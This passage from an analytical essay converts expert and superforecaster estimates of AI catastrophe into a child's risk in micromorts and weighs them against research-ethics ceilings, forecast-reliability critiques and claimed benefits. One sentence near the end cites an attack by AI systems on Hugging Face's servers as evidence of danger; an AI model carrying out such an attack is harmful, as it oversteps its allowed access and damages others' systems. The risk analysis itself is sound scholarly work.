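The panel's most likely disaster, at 62 per cent by 2050, is one that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. If it killed 50 of the world's eight billion people, each person's risk would be 0.006 micromorts. Multiplying by the 62 per cent probability gives one child a risk of about 0.004 micromorts over 24 years, a fifteenth of the risk of an average car trip. This is also below 0.01 micromorts, the level at which Rid and colleagues stop counting a risk.

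The category "at least 50 deaths" includes much larger disasters, which account for nearly all of a child's risk. The panel's slow-progress forecast gives only a 1 per cent chance by 2050 of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, but that adds at least 1,000 micromorts to a child's risk. This is about 250,000 times as much as a 62 per cent chance of an event that kills exactly 50 people.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study with the threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, falls in between. A million deaths spread evenly across the world's population is a risk of 125 micromorts per person. A 10 per cent chance of exactly a million deaths between 2025 and 2030 therefore gives a child about 12 micromorts over five years, or 0.007 a day. The total is slightly above the anaesthetic's 10 micromorts, and the daily figure is about a ninth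 of the risk of an average car trip. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of a child's risk, because the study's catastrophes include financial losses that kill nobody and disasters that kill far more than a million people.

### A danger that changes over time

The daily figures so far are based on a constant danger. We can test this because the panel gave probabilities for three dates, and the difference between the probabilities for one date and the next shows how much danger the median expert expects in between. If the danger were constant, the hazard rate would be the same in all three periods.

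| Period | Slow progress, hazard per year | Rapid progress, hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.018% | 0.22% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.046% | 0.21% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.020% | 0.11% |
| Constant rate that gives the 2100 forecast | 0.027% | 0.14% |

If AI progress is rapid, the danger stays level until 2050 and then halves. If progress is slow, the danger rises to two and a half times its starting level after 2030 and later falls. The forecast for each date is a separate median, so neither pattern necessarily matches any one expert's view, but the forecasts are the best available guide to timing.

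The slow scenario therefore looks safest in the years that the lowest forecast covers. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of people, a child's risk would rise from 0.05 micromorts a day before 2031 to 0.13 a day in the following two decades, about the risk of two average car trips. A parent who accepted the daily figure for a four-year-old in 2026 would be relying on a figure that no longer applies when the child is eight.

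The tournament's superforecasters expected an even steeper rise. Their median for AI extinction was about one in a million by 2030 and 0.38 per cent by 2100. A constant annual risk that added up to 0.38 per cent by 2100 would add up to about 0.04 per cent by 2030, nearly 400 times their forecast. On their forecast, the daily risk before 2031 is less than a hundredth of the risk of an average car trip, and almost all the danger to a child born now comes later in life.

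The risk could also be concentrated in a short period, such as the few years after AI systems first surpass people at most work, and an average over a long period would not show this. If all of the panel's 10 per cent fell within five years, the daily risk in those years would be about 6 to 58 micromorts instead of 0.4 to 4, although the total over the century would be the same.

### Childhood and lifetime windows

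One natural period to use is from now until the child's eighteenth birthday, when a guardian's authority usually ends. The next table uses the changing hazard rates above. Its last column gives the total risk from two average car trips a day over the same years, at 0.06 micromorts a trip through age 14 and 0.4 from age 15.

| Child, from mid-2026 | Slow progress, micromorts | Rapid progress, micromorts | Two car trips a day, micromorts |
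|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn, 18 years | 700 to 7,000 | 3,700 to 37,000 | 1,500 |
| Ten-year-old, 8 years | 240 to 2,400 | 1,700 to 17,000 | 1,100 |
| Sixteen-year-old, 2 years | 36 to 360 | 450 to 4,500 | 580 |

On the slow forecast, the sixteen-year-old's risk from AI is lower than the risk from car travel even if a catastrophe would kill everyone, while the newborn's is lower only if it would kill no more than about a fifth of people. This is partly because the newborn is exposed for longer, and partly because older teenagers have more car accidents, which raises the risk used for comparison. Two average car trips a day carry a total risk of about 660 micromorts, or 0.07 per cent, over the first 15 years of life, and a larger risk over the remaining three.

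If AI progresses rapidly, the newborn and the ten-year-old face more risk from it than from car travel, whatever share of people the catastrophe kills.

Counting risk only up to age eighteen leaves out most of the danger in the longer forecasts. It would be odd for a guardian to ignore a harm because it comes after the child grows up, and research practice counts later harms too, such as those from radiation. A child born in 2026 would be 74 in 2100, so forecasts to 2100 cover close to a lifetime. They slightly overstate the lifetime risk, because some of these children would die of other causes before a late catastrophe.

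The matching road figure is the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash, which Geier puts at 1 in 120, or about 8,300 micromorts. The median superforecaster's estimate for AI extinction, 3,800 micromorts, is less than half of that, and the median AI expert's, 30,000, is more than three times as high. The panel's slow forecast for 2100 runs from about a quarter of the road figure to more than twice it, and its rapid forecast runs from slightly more than the road figure to twelve times as much. A lifetime of driving is a generous standard, though, because adults choose to do most of that driving and benefit greatly from it.

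### Estimates with no end date

Estimates with no end date, such as Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent for human extinction, have no value for *T*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also reports Elon Musk's estimate of up to 20 per cent and Dario Amodei's 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's estimate fails at the first step of the conversion because he did not say how many people would die.

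For the others, we can still calculate how long the period would have to be for the risk to fall to a given limit. A 10 per cent chance of extinction matches the risk of one average car trip a day only if it is spread over about 4,800 years, and one riskier trip a day only if it is spread over about 480 years. If Hinton means a period anything like the lifetime of a child born now, his figure exceeds both limits, even though he gives no date.

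At the low end, LeCun's estimate of under 0.01 per cent is at most 100 micromorts for each child if everyone dies. Spread over about four and a half years or longer, that is no more than the risk of one average car trip a day. His estimate has no date, but that could matter only if he thinks nearly all the danger comes very soon.

### Research radiation and deaths decades later

A child exposed to AI risk today might die of it in forty years. Research ethicists have long dealt with one such delayed harm, cancer from radiation. The US Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) reviewed a 1963 study at the Los Alamos Laboratory in which researchers gave small amounts of radioactive iodine to eight healthy children. The committee concluded that the main risk of such studies was cancer years or even decades after the exposure.

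In current practice, harm that appears years after a study still counts as a risk of that study. *Revisions to the Radiation Dose Disclosure in Consent Forms* (Doubrovin, 2026) gives the rules at Columbia University's medical centre. For a research radiation dose of 3 to 100 millisieverts (mSv), the consent form must state the added chance of cancer "many years in the future" as a single figure covering the rest of the person's life. For studies with children, Columbia recommends calculating the risk for a ten-year-old girl, or for a younger child if the study is aimed at younger children.

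Review boards don't divide the added cancer risk from radiation by the number of days the child has left to live. If they did, a dose that gave a child a 1 in 1,000 chance of fatal cancer over the next 60 years would come to about 0.05 micromorts a day, and boards would treat it as less risky than a car trip. A guardian who treated the AI risk as boards treat radiation would count the risk over the child's whole lifetime, including the years after the child turns eighteen.

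However, the doses that boards accept as minimal imply a larger risk of death than a single car trip. Columbia calls the risk "minimal" for doses under 3 mSv, which is less than people typically receive from natural sources in a year, and the consent form gives no probability of cancer. The review board in Philadelphia is stricter and generally allows 1 mSv a year. Radiation protection specialists usually assume a chance of fatal cancer of about 5 per cent per sievert, averaged over all ages. On that assumption, 1 mSv carries about 50 micromorts, and children are more sensitive than average.

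The Philadelphia board's yearly limit on radiation is 50 micromorts, which is the risk of more than 800 average car trips for a young child. Two average trips a day add up to 44 micromorts in a year, so the limit and the car-trip risk are fairly close when both are counted by the year. On the panel's slow forecast, a child's risk from AI before 2031 is 18 to 180 micromorts a year. That risk is within 50 micromorts if a catastrophe would kill no more than about 28 per cent of people.

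This agreement is limited evidence, because boards may have accepted low doses without accepting 50 micromorts. Columbia's consent form tells volunteers that scientists are uncertain about the risk at low doses and that "there may be no risk at all". *Risk of hematological malignancies from CT radiation exposure in children*, a study of blood cancers, describes the risk from doses below 100 milligray, the range of most diagnostic scans, as unclear when the research began. The University of Michigan's guide for researchers describes the risk below 10 mSv as too small to measure and compares doses of 10 to 50 mSv with everyday risks such as driving a car. The top of that range is fifty times the dose that the Philadelphia board treats as minimal for children, so universities evidently apply the comparison with driving to different doses.

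Radiation limits also apply to a volunteer's combined dose from all studies. Fong, Martine and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Implementation of a Radiation Safety Screening Protocol*, report that a US Food and Drug Administration committee recommends keeping an adult volunteer's total below 50 mSv a year. The recommendation is based on a model in which every dose does some harm and the harm adds up over a lifetime.

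Researchers often do not check volunteers' earlier radiation exposure, though. Fong and colleagues looked at 92 registered studies that used one kind of radioactive brain scan. Only 1 per cent specified how much earlier radiation would exclude a volunteer, and 37 per cent reported no screening for it. When the team screened 101 older adults for its own study, it had to exclude 17 of them. Adding up risks from different sources is an accepted principle in research, but it was not common practice in these studies.

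### Whether the ceiling applies per study, per day or in total

Research rules limit the risk of each study. A study has a start and an end, and a parent can refuse to enroll a child. If AI development counts as one long study with every child enrolled, a child's risk over the whole period must stay within that limit. The panel's lowest forecast is then 8 to 80 times even a generous limit of 10 micromorts.

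This approach is flawed because the result depends on the period the forecaster chooses. The panel's slow forecast for 2100 describes the same danger as its forecast for 2030, but it gives 25 times the risk because it covers seventy more years. Any danger that continues for long enough will exceed a fixed ceiling. Two average car trips in one day already exceed a limit of one trip, so on this reading the rule would forbid the ordinary car travel it was based on.

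A daily ceiling avoids that problem by comparing rates, but it is far looser than anything boards seem to allow. A study that exposed a child to the risk of one average car trip every day for four and a half years would add about 99 micromorts. Most of the board chairs surveyed by Shah and colleagues rated one dose of an antibiotic with a tenth of that risk as more than a minor increase over minimal risk. They also counted repetition against a study, since far fewer rated a weekly blood draw for six months as minimal risk than rated a single draw that way.

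Federal advice is similar. In HHS's *Recommendations regarding risk in research involving children*, a committee recommended that boards call a procedure minimal risk only if its harms are no worse than those of daily life in how long they last, how they accumulate and whether they can be reversed. It treated this comparison as an upper limit and wanted boards to judge a study's procedures individually and together. For a minor increase over minimal risk, it asked that any potential harm be transient and reversible, but accepted that nobody can rule out every severe event.

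A risk of death is acceptable only if its probability is very low, so a daily allowance that sets no limit on the total probability is hard to justify.

The third comparison adds up both risks over the same years, as in the table of childhood windows. It is the fairest of the three because a longer window raises both totals, and it is close to how boards treat radiation. However, the resulting limit is a daily ceiling multiplied by the number of days, so its strictness depends on how many car trips a person counts.

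*A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life* doesn't specify a number of trips. Many children probably make about two a day, but Binik's argument works best for trips that don't benefit the child, such as a parent's errand. If a child makes one such trip a week, the limit over four and a half years is about 14 micromorts, and the panel's lowest forecast is 6 to 57 times that limit. If the limit is based on two trips a day, the forecast falls within it only if a catastrophe would kill no more than about a quarter of people.

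So the unit decides the result for the lowest forecasts and hardly affects the others. In the table below, "yes" means that the child's converted risk is no higher than the ceiling. The daily columns assume that the danger is constant. In the last column, the ceiling is the total risk of two average trips a day over the forecast's own window, at the rate for children of 14 and under. The table uses the upper limit of LeCun's estimate and assumes that everyone dies. If the last column allowed one errand a week instead of two trips a day, its ceiling would be one-fourteenth as high, and only two of the ten rows would be sure to pass: the tournament's 5th percentile and the event with 50 deaths.

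| Forecast | Whole window within one average trip (0.06) | Whole window within one anaesthetic (10) | Each day within one average trip (0.06) | Each day within one riskier trip (0.6) | Total within two average trips a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event with exactly 50 deaths, 62% by 2050 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tournament, 5th percentile, extinction by 2100 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
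| LeCun, 0.01%, no end date | No | No | If spread over at least 4.6 years | If spread over at least six months | If spread over at least 2.3 years |
| Panel, slow progress, 0.08% by 2030 | No | No | If at most 12% of people die | Yes | If at most 25% die |
| Tournament, median superforecaster, extinction by 2100 | No | No | No | Yes | No, narrowly |
| Panel, slow progress, 2% by 2100 | No | No | No | If at most 80% die | If at most 16% die |
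| Panel, rapid progress, 10% by 2100 | No | No | No | If at most 15% die | No |
| Panel, rapid progress, 1% by 2030 | No | No | No | No, narrowly if 10% die | No |
| Tournament, median AI expert, extinction by 2100 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hubinger, extinction, over 10% in ten years | No | No | No | No | No |

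## Whether an expert's guess can be held against an accident rate

Readers can check the figure of 0.06 micromorts for a car trip against records of road deaths, but they can't check a forecast of AI catastrophe that way because no such catastrophe has happened. Converting the forecast to a daily risk doesn't make the judgement behind it any better.

### The case against the numbers

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to look at similar past events, as insurers do for car accidents. Using a different set of past drivers might change an insurer's estimate by 20 per cent. The second is to reason from a reliable model. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a giant asteroid impact because thousands of small impacts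 show how quickly the frequency falls as size increases. The third, for a forecaster who has neither, is personal judgement, which they regard as a guess.

Experts who estimate the risk of human extinction from AI find neither past events nor a good model to base their estimates on. Some people have compared such an extinction with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution or accidents that killed many people. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build an AI far more capable than humans, or to lose control of it.

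A good track record can sometimes replace an explanation, but Narayanan and Kapoor show that it is almost no evidence of how good someone's forecasts of rare events are. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast. One always reports it, and the other does too except that they never go below 1 per cent, even for a one-in-a-million event. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method, and about a trillion under another, to be 95 per cent sure that the more accurate forecaster would score higher.

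A superforecaster with an excellent record on elections could overstate the risk of extinction ten-thousandfold without anyone noticing. This criticism applies especially to the median superforecaster's estimate of a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, because the main reason to trust it is the group's success on other questions. Scoring can also encourage overstatement. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to answer near the top of their range.

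Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, adding that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They do not object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which produced the slow and rapid forecasts, and considers its work extremely valuable. But the original essay also dismisses the 2022 tournament's figures for catastrophes short of extinction, so the criticism probably applies to the panel's question about the death of a tenth of humanity.

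The journalist Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls such a probability "a hunch with a percent sign" and contrasts it with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which are based on more than a century of safety data. She also thinks that combining many experts' guesses only turns many baseless numbers into one, but averaging can cancel errors when people err in different directions. A better reason for doubt, from Narayanan and Kapoor, is that most forecasters may share the same biases.

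*If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026) quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz as saying that predictions "are all over the place because we are clueless". She compares the superforecasters' figure with one from nine other forecasters, who in 2023 gave a 30.5 per cent chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. However, she also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which suggests that she has some reason to think the risk is small and so is not entirely clueless about it.

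The critics also misstate the figures. Shendruk and The Irish Times both end Hubinger's ten-year window in 2030, which more than doubles the yearly risk.

### Disagreement, selection and wording

Readers usually trust experts who agree with each other, but the newsletter writer Richard Hanania points out that AI researchers disagree. In the December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, the middle half of their estimates of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment ran from 1 to 25 per cent. Hanania asks what a non-expert is supposed to do with such numbers.

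This disagreement matters less than it seems for a comparison with research ceilings. Even a 1 per cent chance by 2100 of an event that kills half of humanity gives a child a risk of about 0.18 micromorts a day, the same as three average car trips. The middle half of the researchers therefore all put the risk above that of one average trip a day and disagree only about how far above. The lowest quarter includes some who would put it below that of one trip.

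Disagreement among experts is less worrying than a bias they all share. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect such a bias, because people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and their colleagues then reinforce the belief. They also think people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

AI Impacts has replied to a related criticism, that worried researchers are more likely to answer its survey. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Even if the least worried 5 per cent had dropped out and another 5 per cent had skipped the question, the median answer would still have been 5 per cent. The median was also 5 per cent among researchers who had thought little or not at all about the effects of machines smarter than humans.

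AI Impacts found some bias. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who studied as undergraduates in Asia also took part less often, but gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment. Both effects seem too small to change the result much.

This reply deals well with who answers the surveys, but not with who becomes an AI researcher. The same is true of *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), which notes that most of the researchers surveyed in 2024 were academics without company ties, and that 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. This makes it unlikely that the worry is a sales tactic, but academics could still share a mistaken view of how powerful AI will become.

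AI Impacts says that it deliberately varied the wording of the question and assigned people to the versions at random. At least 95 per cent answered some version, though critics who looked at only one thought that most people had skipped the subject. The median answer to each version was either 5 or 10 per cent, so the changes in wording had only a modest effect.

The 2022 tournament's researchers gave one group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The group's estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who received the ordinary question. A 5 per cent estimate reduced by that much would be around 0.1 micromorts over the whole period, close to the risk of one or two average car trips.

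AI Impacts doubts that its respondents mean such tiny numbers when they write 5 per cent. Someone who believed in a one-in-a-million chance and wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1. Many respondents gave figures far above 10 per cent, which are hard to explain as mistaken attempts at tiny ones. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had more time to correct such a mistake, gave similar or somewhat higher figures. These are good reasons to doubt that the tiny answers are the true ones, but repeating the experiment with AI researchers would test this more directly, and nobody seems to have done so.

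AI Impacts accepts that individual experts are often inconsistent and inaccurate, and recommends treating its survey results as rough estimates. It also suspects that many respondents were thinking of outcomes other than literal extinction, so a child's risk of death could be well below the published percentage.

Published figures can also influence later ones. No one would be left to score forecasts if humanity went extinct, so the 2022 tournament rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that future participants can now easily aim for the published medians. A later tournament might produce a narrower range of forecasts because people had copied the earlier result, even if no one had learned more about AI.

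### What language models add

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, published in November 2026, shows how hard it is to tell agreement from copying. For the study, the psychologist Julian Kauk put the 2023 AI Impacts question, word for word, to 241 language models. Each model gave a probability, a 90 per cent interval, the most likely cause and a short explanation. He repeated every query five times and averaged the answers because single answers from the same model varied considerably.

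The models' answers clustered around 10 per cent, while the middle 90 per cent of researchers' answers in 2023 ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. Loss of control over AI was the main cause given in 88 per cent of the models' answers.

Newer models' estimates were no higher than older models', but they were closer together. Models that spent longer reasoning gave almost the same estimates with higher upper limits. After Kauk adjusted for other differences, more expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7 per cent for the cheapest to about 13 per cent for the most expensive. Price is a rough sign of ability, so greater ability may lead to higher estimates. The more expensive models may also have absorbed more of what people have written about the subject.

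Eighteen per cent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, which supports Kauk's warning that the answers are not independent judgements. He thinks they probably reflect an average of what people have written, along with developers' choices in training. The answers should therefore count, at best, as one more summary of existing human opinion.

He suggests testing whether models give similar estimates when developers leave published figures out of the training data. Until someone runs that test, the study is better evidence that the estimates are anchored to published figures than that AI is dangerous. It also adds another estimate of 10 per cent to the published figures that people and models will read.

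*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast disasters of several sizes. The systems put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050. These figures do not conflict with those in Kauk's study, which concern a different outcome and different dates. Harford thinks it is useful to forecast smaller disasters too, because people can observe those and may learn from them about the larger risks.

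### Caution when the evidence is weak

Under the 2010 method for judging research risks, expert opinion is weak evidence. Weak evidence can justify more caution, but no rule lets a review board replace a weakly supported estimate with zero.

Boards often have to rely on uncertain predictions because they must judge a new drug before a trial has produced a record of its harms. *Predicting Harms and Benefits in Translational Trials* (2011), a paper about moving treatments from the laboratory to patients, gives the example of semagacestat, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Patients who received it developed dementia earlier than those on a placebo and had more skin cancer.

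Lie, Chan and colleagues (2017), in *Comparative effectiveness research*, consider what ethics committees should do when experts disagree about risks. Their example involves two ways of preventing heart attacks and strokes, both of which can cause serious bleeding. They argue that a committee must find out the range of expert opinion before it decides.

In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 12 per cent or more. Suppose experts gave the same range for the chance that a new drug would kill a healthy child who stood to gain nothing from it. It's hard to imagine a board approving the drug on the grounds that the experts had no similar drugs to go on.

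Research ethics only partly supports the forecasts. Rid and colleagues objected to review boards' reliance on intuition, and most AI forecasts are also unaided judgements. Rid and colleagues' method supports taking the forecasts into account, but it does not show that 10 per cent is a better figure than 0.1 per cent.

The two sides also disagree about who has the burden of proof. A researcher who wants to expose a child to risk must persuade the board that the risk is low enough. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on people who want to restrict AI, because they think a government should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For this reason they leave out arguments that forecasters may underestimate the risk. Whether developers have to show that building advanced AI is safe, or critics have to show that it is dangerous, depends on whether it is like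 enrolling children in a study or like other lawful business.

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would be helpful even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting below their essay replies that, given the uncertainty, the risk could also be high, and asks why policies should not have to be helpful in that case too. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that they favour other measures, such as earlier warning of new dangers, but the fact that forecasts are unreliable does not show that these measures would be enough.

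AI Impacts adds that decisions about AI depend on guesses about the future, even when nobody states those guesses. The mathematician Timothy Gowers is also unsure how worried to be, and says in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he is uncertain and the stakes are so high. He calculates that cutting the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save more than eight million lives on average.

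Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI extinction, but in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026) they accept it for pandemics, where they think governments have ignored well-supported warnings.

### A calculation for someone who is unsure

People can distrust the forecasts without believing that the risk is zero. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research could show that it is zero. One example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 before further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider catastrophe from AI pursuing the wrong goals a speculative risk.

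A guardian can weight the forecasts by how much they trust them. Suppose the guardian thinks AI either has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone by 2100 or poses no risk at all. Let *c* be the guardian's degree of belief that the 5 per cent figure is right. The child's risk over the whole period is then *c* × 5 per cent, or 50,000*c* micromorts. To keep this below the 0.6 micromorts of one riskier car trip, *c* must be below 0.000012, or about 1 in 83,000.

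The daily comparison is much less demanding. A 5 per cent chance spread evenly from mid-2026 to 2100 is about 1.9 micromorts a day. The average risk is therefore 1.9*c* micromorts a day, which stays below 0.6 if *c* is at most about 0.3. The table shows the highest credence each ceiling allows.

| Ceiling | Highest credence in the 5% figure |
|---|---|
| One average car trip for the whole period | 1 in 830,000 |
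| One riskier car trip for the whole period | 1 in 83,000 |
| One general anaesthetic for the whole period | 1 in 5,000 |
| One average car trip a day | About 3% |
| Two average car trips a day | About 6% |
| One riskier car trip a day | About 30% |

These limits double if a catastrophe would kill half of humanity instead of everyone. The calculation can also count the same doubt twice. A forecaster who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is dangerous, and a 50 per cent chance of extinction if it is, will report 5 per cent. That figure already includes the possibility that AI is harmless, so the guardian should reduce it only for other reasons, such as doubts about the forecaster's judgement.

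Waiting to see what happens would teach the guardian very little. If the credence is 30 per cent in 2026 and no catastrophe has happened by the end of 2050, it should fall by less than half a percentage point, because even the 5 per cent forecast makes 25 years without a catastrophe very likely. Research into how AI systems behave, or evidence from smaller disasters, could change the credence much more.

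### When the argument proves too much

If a 1-in-83,000 credence is enough to break the limit, almost any imagined disaster could break it. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what readers would think if they announced, without evidence, an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten years. A sensible guardian would dismiss this, but nobody can prove that the chance of aliens arriving this century and killing everyone is below one in a million. If the guardian allows that one-in-a-million chance, the child's risk is 1 micromort, which is already above the limit of one riskier car trip for the whole period.

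Known dangers also exceed that limit. The 2026 panel's answers imply about a 5 per cent chance that something other than AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. For a child, that is a risk of death of at least 5,000 micromorts, or 500 times the risk of an anaesthetic. Exceeding the limit therefore cannot show that AI is a special problem. An argument that the slightest doubt about AI settles the matter fails because it depends on this limit.

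Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about extinction with Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to act on a tiny chance that God exists. People who count all the lives that might ever exist can reach a similar result for AI. The comparison with research limits avoids this problem because the only harm it includes is the death of one child. But it rules out too much when the ceiling is tiny and covers many decades.

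The alien story adds about 0.00004 micromorts a day, which is well under a daily risk ceiling. A story in which everyone dies would need a probability of about 0.16 per cent to exceed the risk of one average car trip a day until 2100, and about 1.6 per cent to exceed the risk of a more dangerous daily trip. A guardian would want good reasons before assigning any disaster a probability that high.

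The quality of the forecasts matters much more here. The median superforecaster's 0.38 per cent is only about 2.4 times the level that matches one average trip a day, so a modest overestimate would reverse the result. The median AI expert's 3 per cent would have to be about 18 times too high to reverse it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that errors of this size, or much larger, could go unnoticed. They also say they would call someone a techno-optimist only if their estimate were about 0.015 per cent, a thousandth of 15 per cent. That risk would be well below the level of one trip a day, but over the whole period it would still be 15 times the risk of one anaesthetic.

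With AI, unlike the alien story, there is some evidence to discuss. Gowers was disturbed by some details of AI systems' attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This doesn't establish a probability of extinction, but it is a reason to give the danger more credence than an invented one. A guardian who gave the 5 per cent figure even a one-in-twenty chance of being right would put the child's risk at about 0.09 micromorts a day, which is more than the risk of an average car trip and much less than that of a riskier one.

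## From the numbers to a verdict: benefits, shared deaths and other limits

The research ceilings and the AI forecasts combine into an argument with four premises.

1. A guardian may accept a net risk to a child for other people's benefit only up to a ceiling.
2. AI development imposes a net risk of death on children.
3. That risk is above the ceiling when both are in the same unit.
4. The ceiling for research applies to this risk too.

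If all four are true, no guardian could validly accept the risk on a child's behalf. The argument in this form is a reconstruction. Its conclusion should not be attributed to the bioethicists who worked out the ceilings, because they were writing about medical studies, or to the forecasters, because they were not writing about guardians.

Most writers on research with children accept some ceiling on risk, although a utilitarian would raise it whenever other people gained enough. Whether the AI risk exceeds that ceiling depends on the forecast and the unit. Nearly every forecast exceeds it over a whole childhood, while the lowest forecasts fall within it when the benchmark is a daily car trip. The remaining questions are whether the risk to children is a net risk and whether a rule made for research applies to AI at all.

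### Risky surgery

If AI might save a child's life as well as end it, a guardian could not decide by a fixed number of micromorts and would have to weigh the risk against the benefit, as a parent does when a child with leukaemia needs a toxic drug.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, sees AI in roughly this way. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and without radically better medicine everyone now alive will die within decades.

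In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

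The same calculation works for a child. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − *A*/*B*, where the person has *A* years left without superintelligence and *B* years left with it. The table uses 73 years for a newborn, the global life expectancy at birth that Bostrom cites, and an assumed nine years for an 80-year-old.

| Gain if AI goes well | Newborn | Average person | 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
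| Life expectancy of 1,400 years | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| 20 extra years | 22% | 33% | 69% |
| 10 extra years | 12% | 20% | 53% |

The newborn's limit is the lowest in every row because a newborn has the most years to lose. The very high limits depend almost entirely on the 1,400 years. Bostrom calls that figure conservative, since superintelligence might prevent accidents and infections as well as ageing. The bottom rows suit a guardian who expects ordinary medical progress. Even there, a newborn's limit of 12 per cent is 120,000 micromorts, or 12,000 times the risk of death from a general anaesthetic.

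An earlier analysis, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also found that it could easily be rational for humanity to take risks of a few per cent. It added that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept even higher risks, which is a reason not to let them choose for a child.

### What a forecasting panel expects children to gain

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports more modest expectations. In June and July 2026, the Institute asked the panel that had just made forecasts about AI catastrophes to forecast AI's benefits. The median expert expected US life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid.

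We can combine these answers with the panel's catastrophe forecasts. Suppose a girl born in 2026 will live to 85 in the slow scenario and 95 in the rapid one, unless a catastrophe kills her first. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, the risk of it lowers her life expectancy by about 6.4 years in the rapid scenario and 1.1 in the slow one. Her life expectancy is still about four and a half years longer in the rapid scenario. If a catastrophe would kill only a tenth of people, it is about nine and a half years longer.

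This is a serious problem for the argument. By the panel's own median estimates, rapid progress is better for this girl than slow progress, even though it makes her about five times as likely to die in a catastrophe.

However, the result depends heavily on its assumptions. The extra years come after her 85th birthday, while a catastrophe could kill her at ten. If she (or her guardian) values each year 3 per cent less than the one before, which is the middle rate in Bostrom's models, rapid progress is better only if a catastrophe would kill fewer than about 60 per cent of people. The life expectancy figures also describe US death rates in 2100, and many forecasters expected the gains to go mainly to people with higher incomes. A child in a poor family might face the full risk but get only part of the benefit.

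Bostrom's models often give extra weight to life after superintelligence because it should be better as well as longer, and one of his examples treats it as twice as good. The panel expected little change in life satisfaction. On a scale from 0 to 10, the world average was 5.44 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 were only about 5.5 or 5.6, however fast AI advanced. These forecasts don't refute Bostrom, because people may adapt to a much better life and give it the same score, but they give a guardian no reason to double the value of the years after superintelligence.

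### How far child deaths would have to fall

Life expectancy reflects deaths at all ages, but a guardian may care most about whether the child survives childhood. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia puts children's daily risk at 1.5 micromorts, or about 550 a year. This comparison uses that rate for all of childhood, although infants and older teenagers face more risk. AI leaves a child's risk of death in a given year unchanged if it reduces other risks by as much as it adds.

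The median superforecaster's estimate of a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 adds about 49 micromorts a year to a child's risk of death. To offset that, AI would have to cut the child's other risks of death by about 9 per cent. The median AI expert's estimate of 3 per cent adds 390 micromorts a year, and AI would have to cut the other risks by about 71 per cent to offset it. On the panel's rapid forecast for 2030, if a catastrophe would kill more than a quarter of people, even preventing every other child death would not offset the added risk.

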